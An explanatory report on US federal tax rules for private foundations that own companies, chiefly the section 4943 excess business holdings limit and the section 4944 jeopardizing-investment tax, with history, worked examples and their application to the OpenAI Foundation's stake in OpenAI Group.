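# US tax limits on charities that own companies, and whether they could make the OpenAI Foundation sell

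## Private foundations, public charities and the companies they own

US federal tax law sorts charities into private foundations and public charities, and limits how much of a business a private foundation may own. Congress enacted the limit in 1969 as section 4943 of the Internal Revenue Code. A companion rule, section 4944, taxes private foundations on investments risky enough to endanger their charitable work. Public charities are mostly exempt from both rules, so a charity's class can determine whether it may keep a company that it started or that a founder left to it. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that started the company it controls, the maker of ChatGPT.

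### What a charity is and how it comes to own shares

"Charity" here means an organization exempt from federal income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the Code. To qualify, it must operate exclusively for religious, charitable, scientific, educational or a few similar purposes, and none of its net earnings may go to a private shareholder or individual. Most charities are nonprofit corporations under state law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Frequently Asked Questions About Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026), such corporations usually have no shareholders and generally may not hand assets to the people who control them. Donors can normally deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In 1983 the Supreme Court treated these tax advantages as a subsidy to which Congress may attach conditions, much as it would to a cash grant, and the rules on foundations are such conditions.

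Although nobody owns a charity, a charity can own property, including shares in an ordinary company. Some charities receive shares as a gift or bequest, often from the person who built the company, and others buy them. A charity can also create a company. OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit in 2015, set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to expand its research. The charity must use any dividends it receives, and the proceeds if it sells its shares, for its charitable purposes. The company remains an ordinary business and can take on other shareholders who want a return.

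### Owning shares and controlling a board

Tax Notes quotes the court in *Himmel*, a tax case about a company buying back its stock, on three important rights that a share can carry: to vote and thereby exercise control, to take part in earnings, and to share in what remains if the company liquidates. Common stock generally carries all three. But a company can divide these rights among several classes of stock, so the person with the largest claim on the profits may have no say in who runs the business.

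Shareholders exercise control mainly by electing directors, who appoint the chief executive. The Treasury's regulation under section 4943, *§ 53.4943–3* (2010) of the Code of Federal Regulations, therefore normally measures a foundation's voting stock by its power to elect directors. In the regulation's example, a company has two classes of stock, one electing three directors and the other electing five. A foundation owns only a fifth of the shares in the three-director class. That class has three-eighths of the voting power, or 37.5 percent, so the foundation has 7.5 percent, whatever the shares are worth. If the foundation instead owned all of the five-director class, it would have 62.5 percent of the voting power and could elect a majority of the board, even if those shares carried almost no claim on profits.

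Equity without voting power is nonvoting stock, and a foundation can usually keep as much of it as it likes, provided its insiders do not hold too many of the votes. The border between the two kinds of stock takes some care:

- Preferred shares that gain a vote only if the company fails to pay dividends count as nonvoting until that happens.
- Nonvoting shares that the holder can convert into voting shares count as nonvoting until the conversion.
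- A warrant, which is a contractual right to acquire shares later, is not an equity interest at all. Nor is debt, including convertible debt.
- A special majority for changing the company's charter or bylaws makes no difference to the count.

### Which charities are private foundations

Under *Internal Revenue Code § 509*, every 501(c)(3) organization is a private foundation unless it fits one of the listed exceptions. Organizations that fit an exception are usually called public charities.

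The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) presumes that a charity is a private foundation unless the charity notifies it otherwise. According to the IRS's *Private foundations*, the notice is generally due within 27 months of the end of the month in which the charity was organized, and most charities give it in their application for exemption. Churches, and public charities that normally take in $5,000 a year or less, do not have to give notice. Any other charity that fails to give notice could be presumed a private foundation, even if it has thousands of small donors. An organization that becomes a private foundation stays one until it goes through a formal termination under section 507.

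Public charities renew their claim every year on Schedule A, an attachment to the annual return called Form 990. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2026) tell the charity to check one box out of twelve. In brief, the boxes are for:

1. churches and associations of churches;
2. schools with a regular faculty, curriculum and student body;
3. hospitals, and cooperatives that provide services to hospitals;
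4. medical research organizations that work in conjunction with a hospital;
5. organizations that manage and spend money for a public college or university;
6. governments and governmental units;
7. charities that get a substantial part of their support from government or the general public;
8. community trusts, which gather large gifts for the benefit of one area;
9. agricultural research organizations that work with certain colleges;
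10. charities that rely largely on gifts, membership fees and income from their charitable activities, with limited investment income;
11. organizations that test products for public safety;
12. supporting organizations, which exist to serve one or more other public charities.

Several of these categories don't depend on how many people give. A hospital is a public charity even if one billionaire paid to build it. A charity in the seventh category has to pass a public support test, based on where its money came from over five years, and it can pass in one period and fail in a later one. Under the instructions, a charity that no longer fits its old category may check the box for another if it meets the requirements there. If it fits none, it is a private foundation and must file Form 990-PF instead.

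The form a charity files therefore indicates how it classifies itself. OpenAI (2025) used Form 990 for the nonprofit's 2024 return, which chief executive Sam Altman signed on November 17, 2025. The filing is good evidence of the status the nonprofit claims, but weaker evidence that the claim is right, because the charity fills in the form itself and the IRS does not update its own records when a charity checks a new box.

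The law treats the two classes differently because of who controls them. Private foundations often get their money from one person, family or company, and the same small group often runs them. They also tend to make grants to other organizations instead of running their own programs. The Congressional Research Service notes that this gives insiders an opportunity to use the foundation for their own benefit. For example, a business owner could give a controlling block of shares to a foundation, take a tax deduction, and keep running the company through the foundation's board. The categories are only a rough guide to that danger, because a school or hospital with a dominant donor is still a public charity.

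### The rules for foundations and the taxes behind them

Congress enforces the foundation rules through excise taxes. An excise tax falls on a particular act, product or holding, as the federal taxes on gasoline and cigarettes do. A charity's exemption from income tax does not protect it from these excises. The IRS's *Private foundation excise taxes* lists one routine annual tax and five that penalize prohibited conduct:

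- **Investment income (section 4940):** most foundations pay 1.39 percent of their net investment income each year.
- **Self-dealing (section 4941):** sales, loans, leases and most other financial dealings between a foundation and its insiders incur a tax, with some exceptions.
- **Payout (section 4942):** a foundation must distribute roughly 5 percent of the value of its investment assets for charitable purposes each year.
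- **Business holdings (section 4943):** a foundation and its insiders together may generally hold no more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock.
- **Risky investments (section 4944):** a foundation may not make jeopardizing investments, meaning those made without ordinary business care and prudence, so that they endanger its charitable purposes.
- **Improper spending (section 4945):** a foundation owes tax on money it spends on lobbying and on certain grants it fails to supervise.

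The penalties usually come in two stages. The IRS's *Taxes on excess business holdings* lists an initial tax of 10 percent and an additional tax of 200 percent. A foundation with $1 million of stock above the section 4943 limit would owe $100,000 for each tax year that ends while the violation continues, and another $2 million if it still has the stock when the taxable period closes. The second tax is twice what the shares are worth, so in practice it forces the foundation to sell.

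The initial tax applies automatically, but the IRS can set it aside if the foundation had reasonable cause, did not willfully neglect the rule, and corrected the problem in time. The IRS cannot set aside the initial tax on self-dealing. The insider, rather than the foundation, owes that tax, at 10 percent of the amount involved for each year, and a foundation manager who knowingly took part can owe 5 percent.

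To keep its tax exemption, a foundation must have governing documents that require the annual payout and forbid self-dealing, excess business holdings, jeopardizing investments and improper spending. State law often supplies this language. Directors who ignore the limit on business holdings may therefore be breaching the foundation's governing terms as well as exposing it to tax.

Public charities are not completely exempt from section 4943. The Pension Protection Act of 2006 extended the section to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend the grants, and to some supporting organizations. Whether the limit applies to a charity that checks the twelfth box on Schedule A depends on which type of supporting organization it is.

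### Whose shares count: disqualified persons

In applying the limit on business holdings, the Code counts the shares of insiders, whom it calls "disqualified persons," together with the foundation's. Otherwise, a family could avoid the limit by putting 20 percent of its company in a foundation and keeping the other 80 percent, and it would still control the whole company. The term "disqualified person" describes a relationship to the foundation and doesn't imply wrongdoing.

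The IRS's *IRC Section 4946* sets out who counts as a disqualified person. The first group is substantial contributors, meaning anyone who has given the foundation more than $5,000 in total, if that is also more than 2 percent of all the contributions it has received. In a large foundation the percentage sets the threshold. If gifts to date total $100 million, a donor has to give more than $2 million to qualify. The creator of a charitable trust is a substantial contributor regardless of the amount given. Foundation managers, meaning directors, trustees and officers, are disqualified persons even if they have never donated. Anyone who owns more than 20 percent of a company or other entity that is a substantial contributor is also a disqualified person.

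Disqualified persons also include the spouses, ancestors and descendants of all these people, and the descendants' spouses, but not brothers and sisters. A company is a disqualified person if people in these groups together have more than 35 percent of its voting power, and similar tests apply to partnerships, trusts and estates. For section 4943 only, a second private foundation can also count if the same people control it or gave substantially all of its money.

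Courts have applied the definition quite literally. In *Rockefeller v. United States* (1982), a federal court held that a man was a disqualified person because he was descended from a substantial contributor, even though that contributor had died. In *Graham v. Commissioner* (2002), the Tax Court held that a donor did not owe the self-dealing tax because his net contribution was less than 2 percent of the foundation's total. A substantial contributor can lose the status only if neither the donor nor the donor's family has given to or managed the foundation for ten years, and the IRS finds the donor's past gifts insignificant compared with another person's.

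Indirect ownership also counts. The IRS's *Excess business holdings of private foundation defined* gives the example of Tim Jones, a manager of X Foundation. Jones owns half of Y Corporation, which has no active business and owns 80 percent of Z Corporation. The IRS treats half of Y's stake, or 40 percent of Z, as belonging to a disqualified person, which is double the usual limit. If X Foundation owns more than 2 percent of Z, all of the foundation's Z stock is excess.

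### The question for OpenAI

OpenAI Group now runs OpenAI's business. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to advance a stated mission and consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the OpenAI Foundation's stake at 26 percent when the company completed its restructuring in October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft's. Despite holding a minority stake, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, through special rights that no other shareholder has. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported that the Foundation's stake and its rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025.

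A charity, in other words, owns about a quarter of OpenAI and chooses the whole of its board. Do these rules make it sell?

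## The 1969 limit on business holdings: section 4943

Congress wrote section 4943 to stop business owners from keeping control of a company by giving it to a charity they ran. An IRS guide for examiners still describes the purpose in roughly those terms. Much of Congress's evidence came from a report on private foundations that the tax committees of both houses had requested and the Treasury sent them in February 1965.

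### What the Treasury found in 1965

The Treasury Department (1965) surveyed about 1,300 foundations. Roughly 180 of them owned at least 10 percent of some class of a company's stock, 109 owned 20 percent or more, and 40 had a 100 percent interest. One foundation, which the Treasury did not name, controlled 26 corporations, including a big-city newspaper, the largest radio station in its state, several banks and three hotels. Another controlled 45 companies, 15 of which made clothing.

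About two-thirds of the 180 held stock in what the Treasury called a family corporation. In these companies the donor or the donor's relatives also owned shares, and the family and the foundation had at least 20 percent of the votes between them. Owners had two common ways of arranging this:

- **Giving away the votes.** The owner gave voting shares to a foundation that the family ran. The family took a tax deduction, paid no estate tax on those shares, and later passed control of the foundation to the children.
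- **Keeping the votes.** The company issued a large amount of nonvoting stock, which the owner gave to the foundation. The voting shares now represented only a small part of the company's value, so the children could receive them with little or no gift or estate tax.

Both methods were public knowledge. The Treasury quoted a 1960 *Business Week* article: "The real motive behind most private foundations is keeping control of wealth."

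The charity often got very little from this arrangement. One family claimed deductions of almost $2 million for shares it gave to its foundation. The shares seem to have brought the foundation less than $5,000 a year from 1958 through 1961, and nothing in 1962 and 1963. Since the family controlled the company, it decided whether to pay dividends, and the foundation could hardly sell shares that nobody outside the family wanted to buy.

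The Treasury had other complaints, which applied even where no family was involved. Foundation-owned companies could outspend their competitors because they could draw on untaxed capital and their owners rarely pressed for dividends. One foundation's evening newspaper subscribed to seven wire services, while papers of similar size subscribed to between one and three. Favors to insiders were hard to detect in a working business because the IRS would have had to check, for example, whether any of one manufacturer's 800 employees owed their jobs to a donor. Some foundations also kept money in failing companies. Of the 53 companies that one foundation controlled in 1956, 24 lost money that year. Supervising businesses would also leave directors less time for charitable work, especially if they had 26 companies to supervise.

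The survey counted holdings and did not measure how often foundations abused them. The Treasury also selected the foundations, so the percentages may not describe foundations in general. The figures show that the opportunity for abuse was common, but the report relies mainly on examples for how often people took it. The Treasury itself concluded that most foundations operated without tax abuse.

### From the report to the Tax Reform Act

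The House had earlier approved a bill to deny the charitable deduction to donors who controlled both the foundation and the company whose stock they gave it, according to Caplin & Drysdale's *The 1969 Private Foundation Law*. The House committee reasoned that a gift is not complete while the donor still controls what was given.

In 1965 the Treasury proposed two remedies. Under the first, which was similar to the House's idea, a donor whose family kept control of the company could not take the deduction until that control ended or the foundation disposed of the stock. The second was a flat limit on how much of a company a foundation could own. According to HistPhil (2020), the limit was 20 percent of the company's voting power or 20 percent of the value of its equity.

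The Treasury chose 20 percent because a block of that size often carries effective control of a corporation, and because an owner with that much stock will almost inevitably become involved in the company's affairs anyway. It acknowledged that 2, 3 or 4 percent might be enough to control a large public company. The 20 percent figure is therefore a rule of thumb, since a foundation may well dominate a widely held company with 19 percent of the stock but may have no influence with 25 percent if somebody else owns the rest.

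The limit became law as part of a tax bill that also dealt with farm losses, oil wells and bank reserves. Private foundations were one of its 41 areas of reform, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *General Explanation of the Tax Reform Act of 1969* (1970). The House passed the bill by 394 to 30 in August 1969, and the Senate passed its version by 69 to 22 in December. The President signed it on December 30.

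Congress changed the Treasury's design by counting the insiders' shares together with the foundation's, which the Treasury had not proposed for this limit. It also dropped the general test based on value. The ordinary limit applies to votes, so a foundation can own most of a company's value if others hold the votes. It can also exceed the limit with voting shares worth very little.

### The case against the limit

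The Treasury conceded that the limit would also affect foundations that had done nothing wrong. The IRS had found several foundations whose companies made money, whose profits reached charity without undue delay, and whose donors took nothing for themselves. The Treasury accepted that in such cases charity may have gained and nobody lost. But it argued that foundations had no real need to own a business, since most owned none and suffered no noticeable disadvantage, and that the common abuses far outweighed the occasional benefits.

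The first half of that reply isn't very convincing, because a foundation that can manage without a company might still do more good with one. The Treasury's argument about enforcement was stronger. To tell good owners from bad ones, the IRS would have to investigate employment, pay, loans and dividends at every foundation-owned company each year. A fixed percentage is crude, but an examiner can check it from a list of shareholders.

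Some of the 1965 case has also weakened, because the same 1969 Act dealt with several of the abuses directly. It banned most self-dealing and required foundations to pay out money for charity. It also taxed the rent, interest and royalties that a charity collects from a subsidiary it owns more than 80 percent of, which made it harder to take a company's profits out tax-free. The Treasury had partly foreseen this argument. These other rules don't address a foundation's control of a company. A foundation can meet a payout requirement by selling its other assets while the family company still pays no dividend, and a ban on loans and sales to insiders doesn't stop the company from hiring a donor's cousin.

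The Treasury's reasons also seem to apply to charities that aren't private foundations. A newspaper owned by a university has similar advantages over its competitors, and running it can distract the university's trustees just as much. The Treasury studied private foundations because Congress had asked about them, and it expressly made no judgment about whether other charities had similar problems. Congress then applied the limit only to private foundations. That may be sensible if the main worry is a family that runs both the charity and the company, but it is harder to defend if the worry is charities running businesses.

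Foundation leaders came to accept most of the Act. The Capital Research Center quotes McGeorge Bundy, who led the Ford Foundation, as calling it "a generally acceptable framework of regulation." He named one major flaw, the tax on investment income, though he had also remarked that the Act tended to inhibit investments in one or two places. In 2018, Congress accepted part of the objection to the limit on business holdings when it exempted certain companies that a foundation owns outright and that give all their profits to the foundation.

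### How much a foundation may keep

The basic formula, in section 4943(c) of the U.S. Code's *Title 26—Internal Revenue Code*, takes two lines:

*Permitted voting stock = 20 percent − the percentage that disqualified persons own (but never less than zero)*

*Excess = the foundation's percentage − the permitted percentage*

The IRS regulation gives the example of a company with 100 voting shares, each with one vote. The foundation has 30 shares and its insiders have 10. The foundation may keep 20 shares minus the insiders' 10, which leaves 10, so its other 20 are excess business holdings. It could have kept 20 shares if the insiders had owned nothing, but none if they had owned 20 or more.

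Three further rules change the result.

**The 35 percent rule.** The foundation and its insiders may together hold up to 35 percent of a company's votes, rather than 20 percent, if the foundation satisfies the IRS that somebody unconnected with the foundation has effective control of the company. Effective control means the actual power to direct the company's management and policies, whether through shares, a voting trust, a contract or some other arrangement.

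The IRS reads this rule strictly. Its 1983 training text, *IRC 4943*, reprints a ruling on two companies. In both, a foundation held 15 percent of the votes and its insiders held 20 percent. At one company, a single outsider owned the remaining 65 percent and had elected most of the board, so the foundation could keep its shares. At the other, many unconnected people owned the 65 percent. The IRS held that nobody had shown control by an outsider, so all of the foundation's 15 percent was excess. The foundation had to identify a person or cohesive group that had control, and proving that it had none itself would not have been enough. The IRS expected the rule to apply in "relatively few situations," and it is very unlikely to cover a foundation that chooses the board itself.

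**The 2 percent safe harbor.** A foundation has no excess holdings in a company if it owns no more than 2 percent of the votes and no more than 2 percent of the value of all the shares. Foundations controlled by the same people, or funded almost entirely by the same donors, count as one for this purpose. The safe harbor is useful to a foundation whose founding family still owns most of a company, because the basic formula would not let the foundation hold any shares. A foundation that goes above 2 percent on either measure loses the protection for all of its shares.

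**Nonvoting stock.** A foundation may keep any amount of nonvoting stock as long as its insiders hold no more than 20 percent of the votes, or 35 percent where an outsider has effective control. This condition restricts the second method the Treasury described, in which the family kept the voting shares and gave the rest to its foundation. A family that owns 60 percent of the votes, for example, can no longer leave a large block of nonvoting stock in its foundation indefinitely.

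The condition depends only on the insiders' voting stock, not the foundation's. A foundation with far too much voting stock could therefore still keep all its nonvoting stock, provided its insiders own little voting stock. It would have to sell some of its voting stock, but it could keep the share of the profits that comes with its nonvoting stock.

The following cases apply the rules to different combinations of votes.

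| Foundation's votes | Insiders' votes | Outsider in control? | Excess votes | May the foundation keep nonvoting stock? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | No | None | Yes |
| 30% | 10% | No | 20% | Yes |
| 15% | 20% | Yes | None | Yes |
| 15% | 20% | No | 15% | Yes |
| 36% | 0% | Yes | 16% | Yes |
| 5% | 25% | No | 5% | No |
| 1% | 60% | No | None | Only if all its stock is worth 2% of the company or less |

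The fifth case looks odd because one more percentage point of the votes raises the excess from zero to 16 percent. A foundation with 35 percent of the votes has no excess if an outsider controls the company. At 36 percent, it no longer qualifies for the higher limit, so its limit falls to 20 percent.

Similar limits apply to businesses that are not corporations. For a partnership, the IRS measures the share of profits instead of votes. A foundation may not own a sole proprietorship at all, so it generally cannot run an unrelated business directly under its own name.

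### Counting votes when there are several classes of stock

These percentages are simple to find when each share has one vote, but many companies have several classes of stock that elect different numbers of directors. Under the IRS regulation, the fraction of the board that each class elects is multiplied by the fraction of that class the foundation owns, and the results for all the classes are added together.

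For the foundation in the regulation's example, which owns a fifth of the class that elects three of the eight directors, that gives:

*(3 ÷ 8) × 20 percent = 37.5 percent × 20 percent = 7.5 percent of the voting stock*

If none of the foundation's insiders own shares, it is 12.5 points under the limit. In an example from the IRS guide, a foundation owns half of a class of stock that carries 60 percent of the voting rights, so it has 30 percent of the voting stock and is 10 points over the limit.

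The same calculation shows how much a foundation would have to sell. Suppose the foundation in the regulation's example acquired the whole of the three-director class. It would have 37.5 percent of the votes, 17.5 points over the 20 percent limit, and would have to sell about 47 percent of that class to get back to the limit. If instead one class elected the entire board and the foundation owned all of it, the foundation would have 100 percent of the votes and would have to sell four-fifths of the class, even if the shares had almost no claim on the company's profits. The OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint directors may therefore matter more under section 4943 than its 26 percent stake.

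Under the regulation, the power to elect directors "normally" determines the percentage of voting stock. The examples all involve ordinary elections, so they don't settle how the IRS should treat unusual arrangements, such as one class of stock having the right to elect directors and another having the right to remove them.

The count also leaves out treasury stock (shares the company has bought back and holds itself) and shares the company has authorized but never issued. A foundation's percentage can therefore rise without the foundation doing anything, when the company buys back other people's shares.

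### Companies that the limit does not cover

Section 4943 applies only to a "business enterprise." That term excludes three kinds of holding, which a foundation may own without limit.

The most important exclusion is for a functionally related business, whose work must be substantially related to the foundation's charitable purpose. The foundation's need for money and its use of the profits don't count. A brewery that gives all its profits to cancer research is an unrelated business, because brewing beer does not itself help cancer patients. But a foundation that trains people with disabilities could own a shop that sells what they make during their training, an example the Treasury gave when it proposed the exclusion in 1965.

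A business also qualifies if volunteers do substantially all of the work, if it mainly serves the convenience of people such as the foundation's own employees (as a staff cafeteria does), or if it sells donated goods. The IRS does not split a business into parts for this purpose. Its 1983 training text describes a foundation that publishes an educational magazine with commercial advertising. The advertising income may be taxable, but the IRS does not treat the advertising as a separate business holding, so the foundation can keep the whole magazine.

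Cases like these are easy because the product is clearly linked to the purpose. The exclusion is harder to apply to a company that serves a charitable purpose and also earns large commercial profits from the same product. The classification matters because a foundation may own 100 percent of a functionally related business, but usually no more than 20 percent of the votes in an unrelated one.

Program-related investments are also outside the limit. Section 4944 defines these as investments a foundation makes mainly to achieve a charitable purpose, where earning income or a capital gain is not a significant purpose. That test is hard to meet for shares in a company whose other investors bought their shares for profit.

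The last exclusion is for companies that get at least 95 percent of their gross income from passive sources such as dividends, interest, royalties, most rents and capital gains. The IRS normally looks at the company's last complete tax year, but a company that fails on that year's figures can use a ten-year average instead. A holding company that only owns shares may qualify, but the exclusion does not extend to the businesses it holds shares in, because the IRS treats the foundation as owning a proportionate part of the holding company's assets.

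### What the taxes cost

The foundation owes the 10 percent initial tax for each tax year that ends during the taxable period. That period begins on the first day the foundation has excess holdings and ends when the IRS either mails it a notice that it owes the tax or formally assesses the tax. If the foundation still has excess holdings at that point, it also owes the 200 percent additional tax.

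The foundation with 30 shares, whose insiders own 10, shows how the amounts add up. It has 20 excess shares. Suppose each share reaches $1.2 million in the first year, then settles at $1 million and stays there:

- **First year:** 20 shares × $1.2 million × 10 percent = $2.4 million
- **Second year:** 20 shares × $1 million × 10 percent = $2 million
- **Notice arrives, shares still unsold:** 20 shares × $1 million × 200 percent = $40 million

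The foundation would owe $44.4 million for keeping $20 million of stock. Of that, $40 million is the additional tax, which the IRS says does not apply if the foundation gets rid of the whole excess during the correction period, which gives it some more time.

The first-year figure uses the peak price because the tax is calculated for the day when the excess was greatest. If the excess stayed at that level for several days, the highest value on any of them counts. Selling partway through the year therefore does not reduce that year's tax. In one of the regulation's examples, a foundation starts the year with 100 excess shares and sells 70 of them in February at $120 each. By December the price has fallen to $80, but the foundation owes tax on all 100 shares at $120. At the original rate of 5 percent, the tax is $600. Congress doubled the rate in 2006, so the tax would now be $1,200. CustomsMobile's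 copy of the regulations, last checked in September 2026, still has the old rate, but the statute overrides it.

Insiders can reduce the number of shares the foundation must sell by selling their own. If the insiders in the example sold their 10 shares to outsiders, the foundation could keep 20 shares and would need to sell only 10. The foundation cannot meet the limit by selling to its insiders, because their shares also count against it, and the sale would usually be self-dealing. A company that counts as an insider can buy back the foundation's shares only if it makes the same offer to all owners of that stock.

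If a foundation sells shares but imposes material restrictions that prevent the buyer from freely using or disposing of them, the IRS treats the foundation as still owning them until the restrictions end. Restrictions that securities law requires, or that came with the original gift, do not count. A foundation that sells shares to meet the limit but keeps its influence through an agreement about how the buyer will vote could therefore still be treated as owning them.

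A foundation can also go over the limit through no fault of its own, for example when an insider buys more stock. It owes no tax if it sells enough shares within 90 days of when it knew, or should have known, about the event that put it over. Foundations that receive shares as a gift or bequest generally have five years to sell the excess.

In its 1983 training text, the IRS called section 4943 one of the least applied of the major foundation taxes, mainly because Congress had given foundations long periods to sell what they already owned in 1969. How often foundations have paid the tax is therefore a poor way to judge the limit.

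### The 2025 proposal on employee-owned stock

The most recent serious attempt to change section 4943 concerned share buybacks. Some companies are partly owned by an employee stock ownership plan, a retirement plan that holds the company's shares for its workers. When workers leave or retire, the company often buys back their shares. This leaves fewer shares outstanding, so every other shareholder's percentage goes up.

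Suppose a company has 1,000 voting shares and a foundation owns 200 of them, exactly 20 percent. The company buys 200 shares from retiring workers and cancels them. The foundation's 200 shares are now 25 percent of the remaining 800. It has an excess of 5 percent, or 40 shares, even though it bought nothing.

Representative Greg Steube introduced a bill in March 2025 to prevent this. According to congress.wiki's *Reduction of Excess Business Holding Accrual Act* (2025), such buybacks would no longer increase a foundation's percentage. In the example, the IRS would keep counting 1,000 shares and the foundation would stay at 20 percent. The bill would apply only to stock that is not readily tradable on an established market and that the company bought back in 2020 or later, according to a second congress.wiki summary. It would not have changed the 20 percent limit.

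The House included a change to the excess business holdings rules in the budget bill it passed on May 22, 2025. The Senate Finance Committee left it out of the text it released on June 16, as the accounting firm PKF O'Connor Davies noted the next day. The Council on Foundations' *One, Big, Beautiful Bill*, updated in June 2026, confirms that the provision was not in the law President Trump signed on July 4, 2025. The separate House bill has not left the Ways and Means Committee, and Congress Docket's *Reduction of Excess Business Holding Accrual Act* (2025) shows no action on the separate Senate bill after its introduction on April 10, 2025.

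Congress does not appear to have amended section 4943 in 2026. The latest change listed in the official copy of the statute, which the Government Publishing Office certified on February 24, 2026, is the 2018 exception. The 20 percent limit that Congress enacted in 1969 still applies, and a foundation's percentage holding still rises when a company cancels shares it has bought from its workers.

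## The rule against risky investments: section 4944 and state prudence law

Section 4943's 20 percent limit applies to the foundation's share of a company, so a private foundation can stay far below it and still have nearly all its money in one company. A foundation whose only asset is $1 billion of shares in a $1 trillion company owns 0.1 percent of it, but would lose everything if the company failed. Section 4944 addresses that risk by taxing private foundations on jeopardizing investments. State laws on prudent investing also address it, and they apply to public charities as well.

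### The federal test

In its 1965 report, the Treasury criticized foundations that speculated in securities, traded very actively, or bought farmland hoping a city would spread to it. It proposed a flat ban on techniques such as options and short sales. Congress instead enacted a general standard and left the details to regulations (Schmalbeck 2019, *The Lesser Foundation Excise Taxes*).

The main regulation, *Reg. 53.4944-1 Initial Taxes* (copy hosted by Missouri Southern State University), treats an investment as jeopardizing if the foundation's managers, in making it, failed to use ordinary business care and prudence in providing for the foundation's long-term and short-term financial needs. The IRS applies this test as of the day the foundation invests, so an investment that was prudent then can never become jeopardizing later, however much the foundation loses. The IRS examines each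 investment separately but must consider the whole portfolio. A speculative holding may therefore be acceptable as a small part of a large fund, even if it would be reckless as a foundation's only asset.

No type of investment fails automatically. The regulation does list some practices that the IRS will examine closely:

- trading securities on margin, meaning with borrowed money;
- trading commodity futures;
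- investing in working interests in oil and gas wells;
- buying puts, calls and straddles, which are options to sell shares, to buy them, or both;
- buying warrants;
- selling short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of replacing them at a lower price.

The list is out of date. Many foundations now invest in hedge funds, which often sell short and buy options, and Schmalbeck points out that state law allows this.

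The regulation's main example is a foundation with $100,000 whose manager buys shares in three companies, all at favorable prices. Company X has a long record of good earnings, so the foundation's $5,000 investment in it is safe from the tax. The foundation puts $10,000 into Company Y, which has a promising product but has had large losses in some years and has too little capital. It puts $8,000 into Company Z, a young business whose new product has to compete with an established alternative. The investments in Y and Z may both be jeopardizing. In a 1988 training text, *Investments That Jeopardize Charitable Purposes*, the IRS noted that the regulation gives no reason for this result. The IRS pointed to the risk, the lack of income, and the combined 18 percent share of the portfolio in Y and Z.

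Schmalbeck objects that this standard would have kept foundations from buying shares in Microsoft, Apple and Facebook when they were cheapest. The objection is probably too harsh, because the same two purchases pass in the regulation's next example. There, the foundation's money and other investments made at the same time should fix Y's shortage of capital, and Z's managers have started successful businesses before and already have substantial orders. A foundation can therefore buy shares in a startup, but its managers need better evidence than a promising product.

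### The taxes on foundations and managers

The rates and caps below come from the statute, *Taxes on investments which jeopardize charitable purpose* (U.S. Code, 2011). As with section 4943, the published regulation, *§ 53.4944-1*, still has the old 5 percent rate.

| Who pays | Initial tax | Additional tax if the problem remains |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation | 10% of the amount invested, for each tax year or part of one | 25% of the amount invested |
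| A manager who knowingly approved the investment | 10% for each tax year or part of one, up to $10,000 per investment | 5% if the manager refuses to help correct it, up to $20,000 per investment |

Part of a year counts as a full year for this tax. In one of the IRS's examples, a foundation buys $100,000 of bonds on December 31, 1984, and the IRS mails a notice of tax on January 2, 1987. The foundation has held the bonds for just over two years but owes the tax for four, which would be $40,000 at today's rate.

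The foundation can stop the tax from building up by selling the investment and reinvesting the proceeds prudently. The IRS can also excuse the initial tax for reasonable cause, as it can under section 4943.

A manager owes tax only if he knew the facts that made the investment jeopardizing, knew that it might break the law, and either realized that it did or negligently failed to check. He ordinarily owes no tax if he disclosed all the facts and relied on a lawyer's reasoned written opinion or a qualified investment adviser's written advice.

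The IRS's training text illustrates these rules with two managers, A and B. A tells B that some unrated bonds have a top credit rating, and B agrees to let the foundation buy $500,000 of them. B owes no tax, even if he was careless, because he didn't know the truth. A's initial tax at today's rate would be $50,000 for a single year, but the cap reduces it to $10,000. When the IRS objects, A refuses to sell. B sells the bonds anyway, for $100,000, and sues A for the rest.

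In the IRS's tentative view, the lost $400,000 is still in jeopardy until somebody restores it, so the foundation owes an additional tax of $100,000. A's additional tax would be at least $25,000, but it is capped at $20,000. The charity that A misled could therefore owe several times as much tax as A.

### What section 4944 leaves out

Section 4944 does not apply to an investment that somebody else made and then gave to the foundation. If a founder leaves a foundation $500 million of stock in a risky company, the foundation has not invested anything. The same is true if a donor buys a warrant and gives it to the foundation. If the foundation pays part of the price, only its payment counts as an investment, so a foundation that pays $2 million for shares worth $10 million has invested $2 million.

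**Corporate reorganizations.** Section 4944 does not apply to shares a foundation receives solely because a company it already owns goes through a reorganization as defined in section 368(a) of the Code, which covers certain mergers, share exchanges and changes to a company's capital structure. But if the foundation changes the form or terms of an investment in some other way, the IRS treats it as a new investment made on that date, even if the original was a gift. In the training text's example, the borrower on a sound loan from 1975 asks in 1987 to raise the unpaid balance from $350,000 to $500,000 and to take longer to repay it. The foundation's managers have to judge the loan again, using the facts of 1987.

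**Program-related investments**, which fall outside section 4943, are also exempt from section 4944, according to the IRS's *IRC Section 4944(c)*. Profit can't be a significant purpose of such an investment, and influencing legislation or elections can't be a purpose at all, but the investment can still make money. For example, a foundation can lend at ordinary commercial rates to a small business in a run-down area if banks consider the business too risky and the foundation's aim is to help the business's disadvantaged owners. A $2 million loan to a large, creditworthy manufacturer also qualifies if the terms are generous and require the manufacturer to put its new distribution center in a deteriorated area it would otherwise have avoided.

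The IRS has applied the exception to a pledge that would be hard to defend as an ordinary investment. In *Private Letter Ruling 201442061* (2014), a foundation pledged securities to support a hospital's bonds. The hospital needed the pledge to get an investment-grade credit rating and affordable financing. The foundation would earn nothing if the hospital met its obligations and could lose a great deal if it didn't. The IRS held that the pledge was program-related because it advanced the foundation's health care purposes. It also counted the full market value of the securities toward the foundation's required annual payout.

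An investment can lose this status if circumstances change critically, for example if it begins to serve the managers' private interests. The initial tax cannot apply until 30 days after the foundation learns of the change.

### A holding that grows until it dominates

Suppose a foundation with $100 million buys $5 million of shares in an established, profitable company. The purchase is 5 percent of a diversified portfolio and is plainly prudent. Twenty years later the shares are worth $300 million. The foundation's other investments are worth only $100 million because it has spent most of their returns, so three-quarters of its wealth is now in one company.

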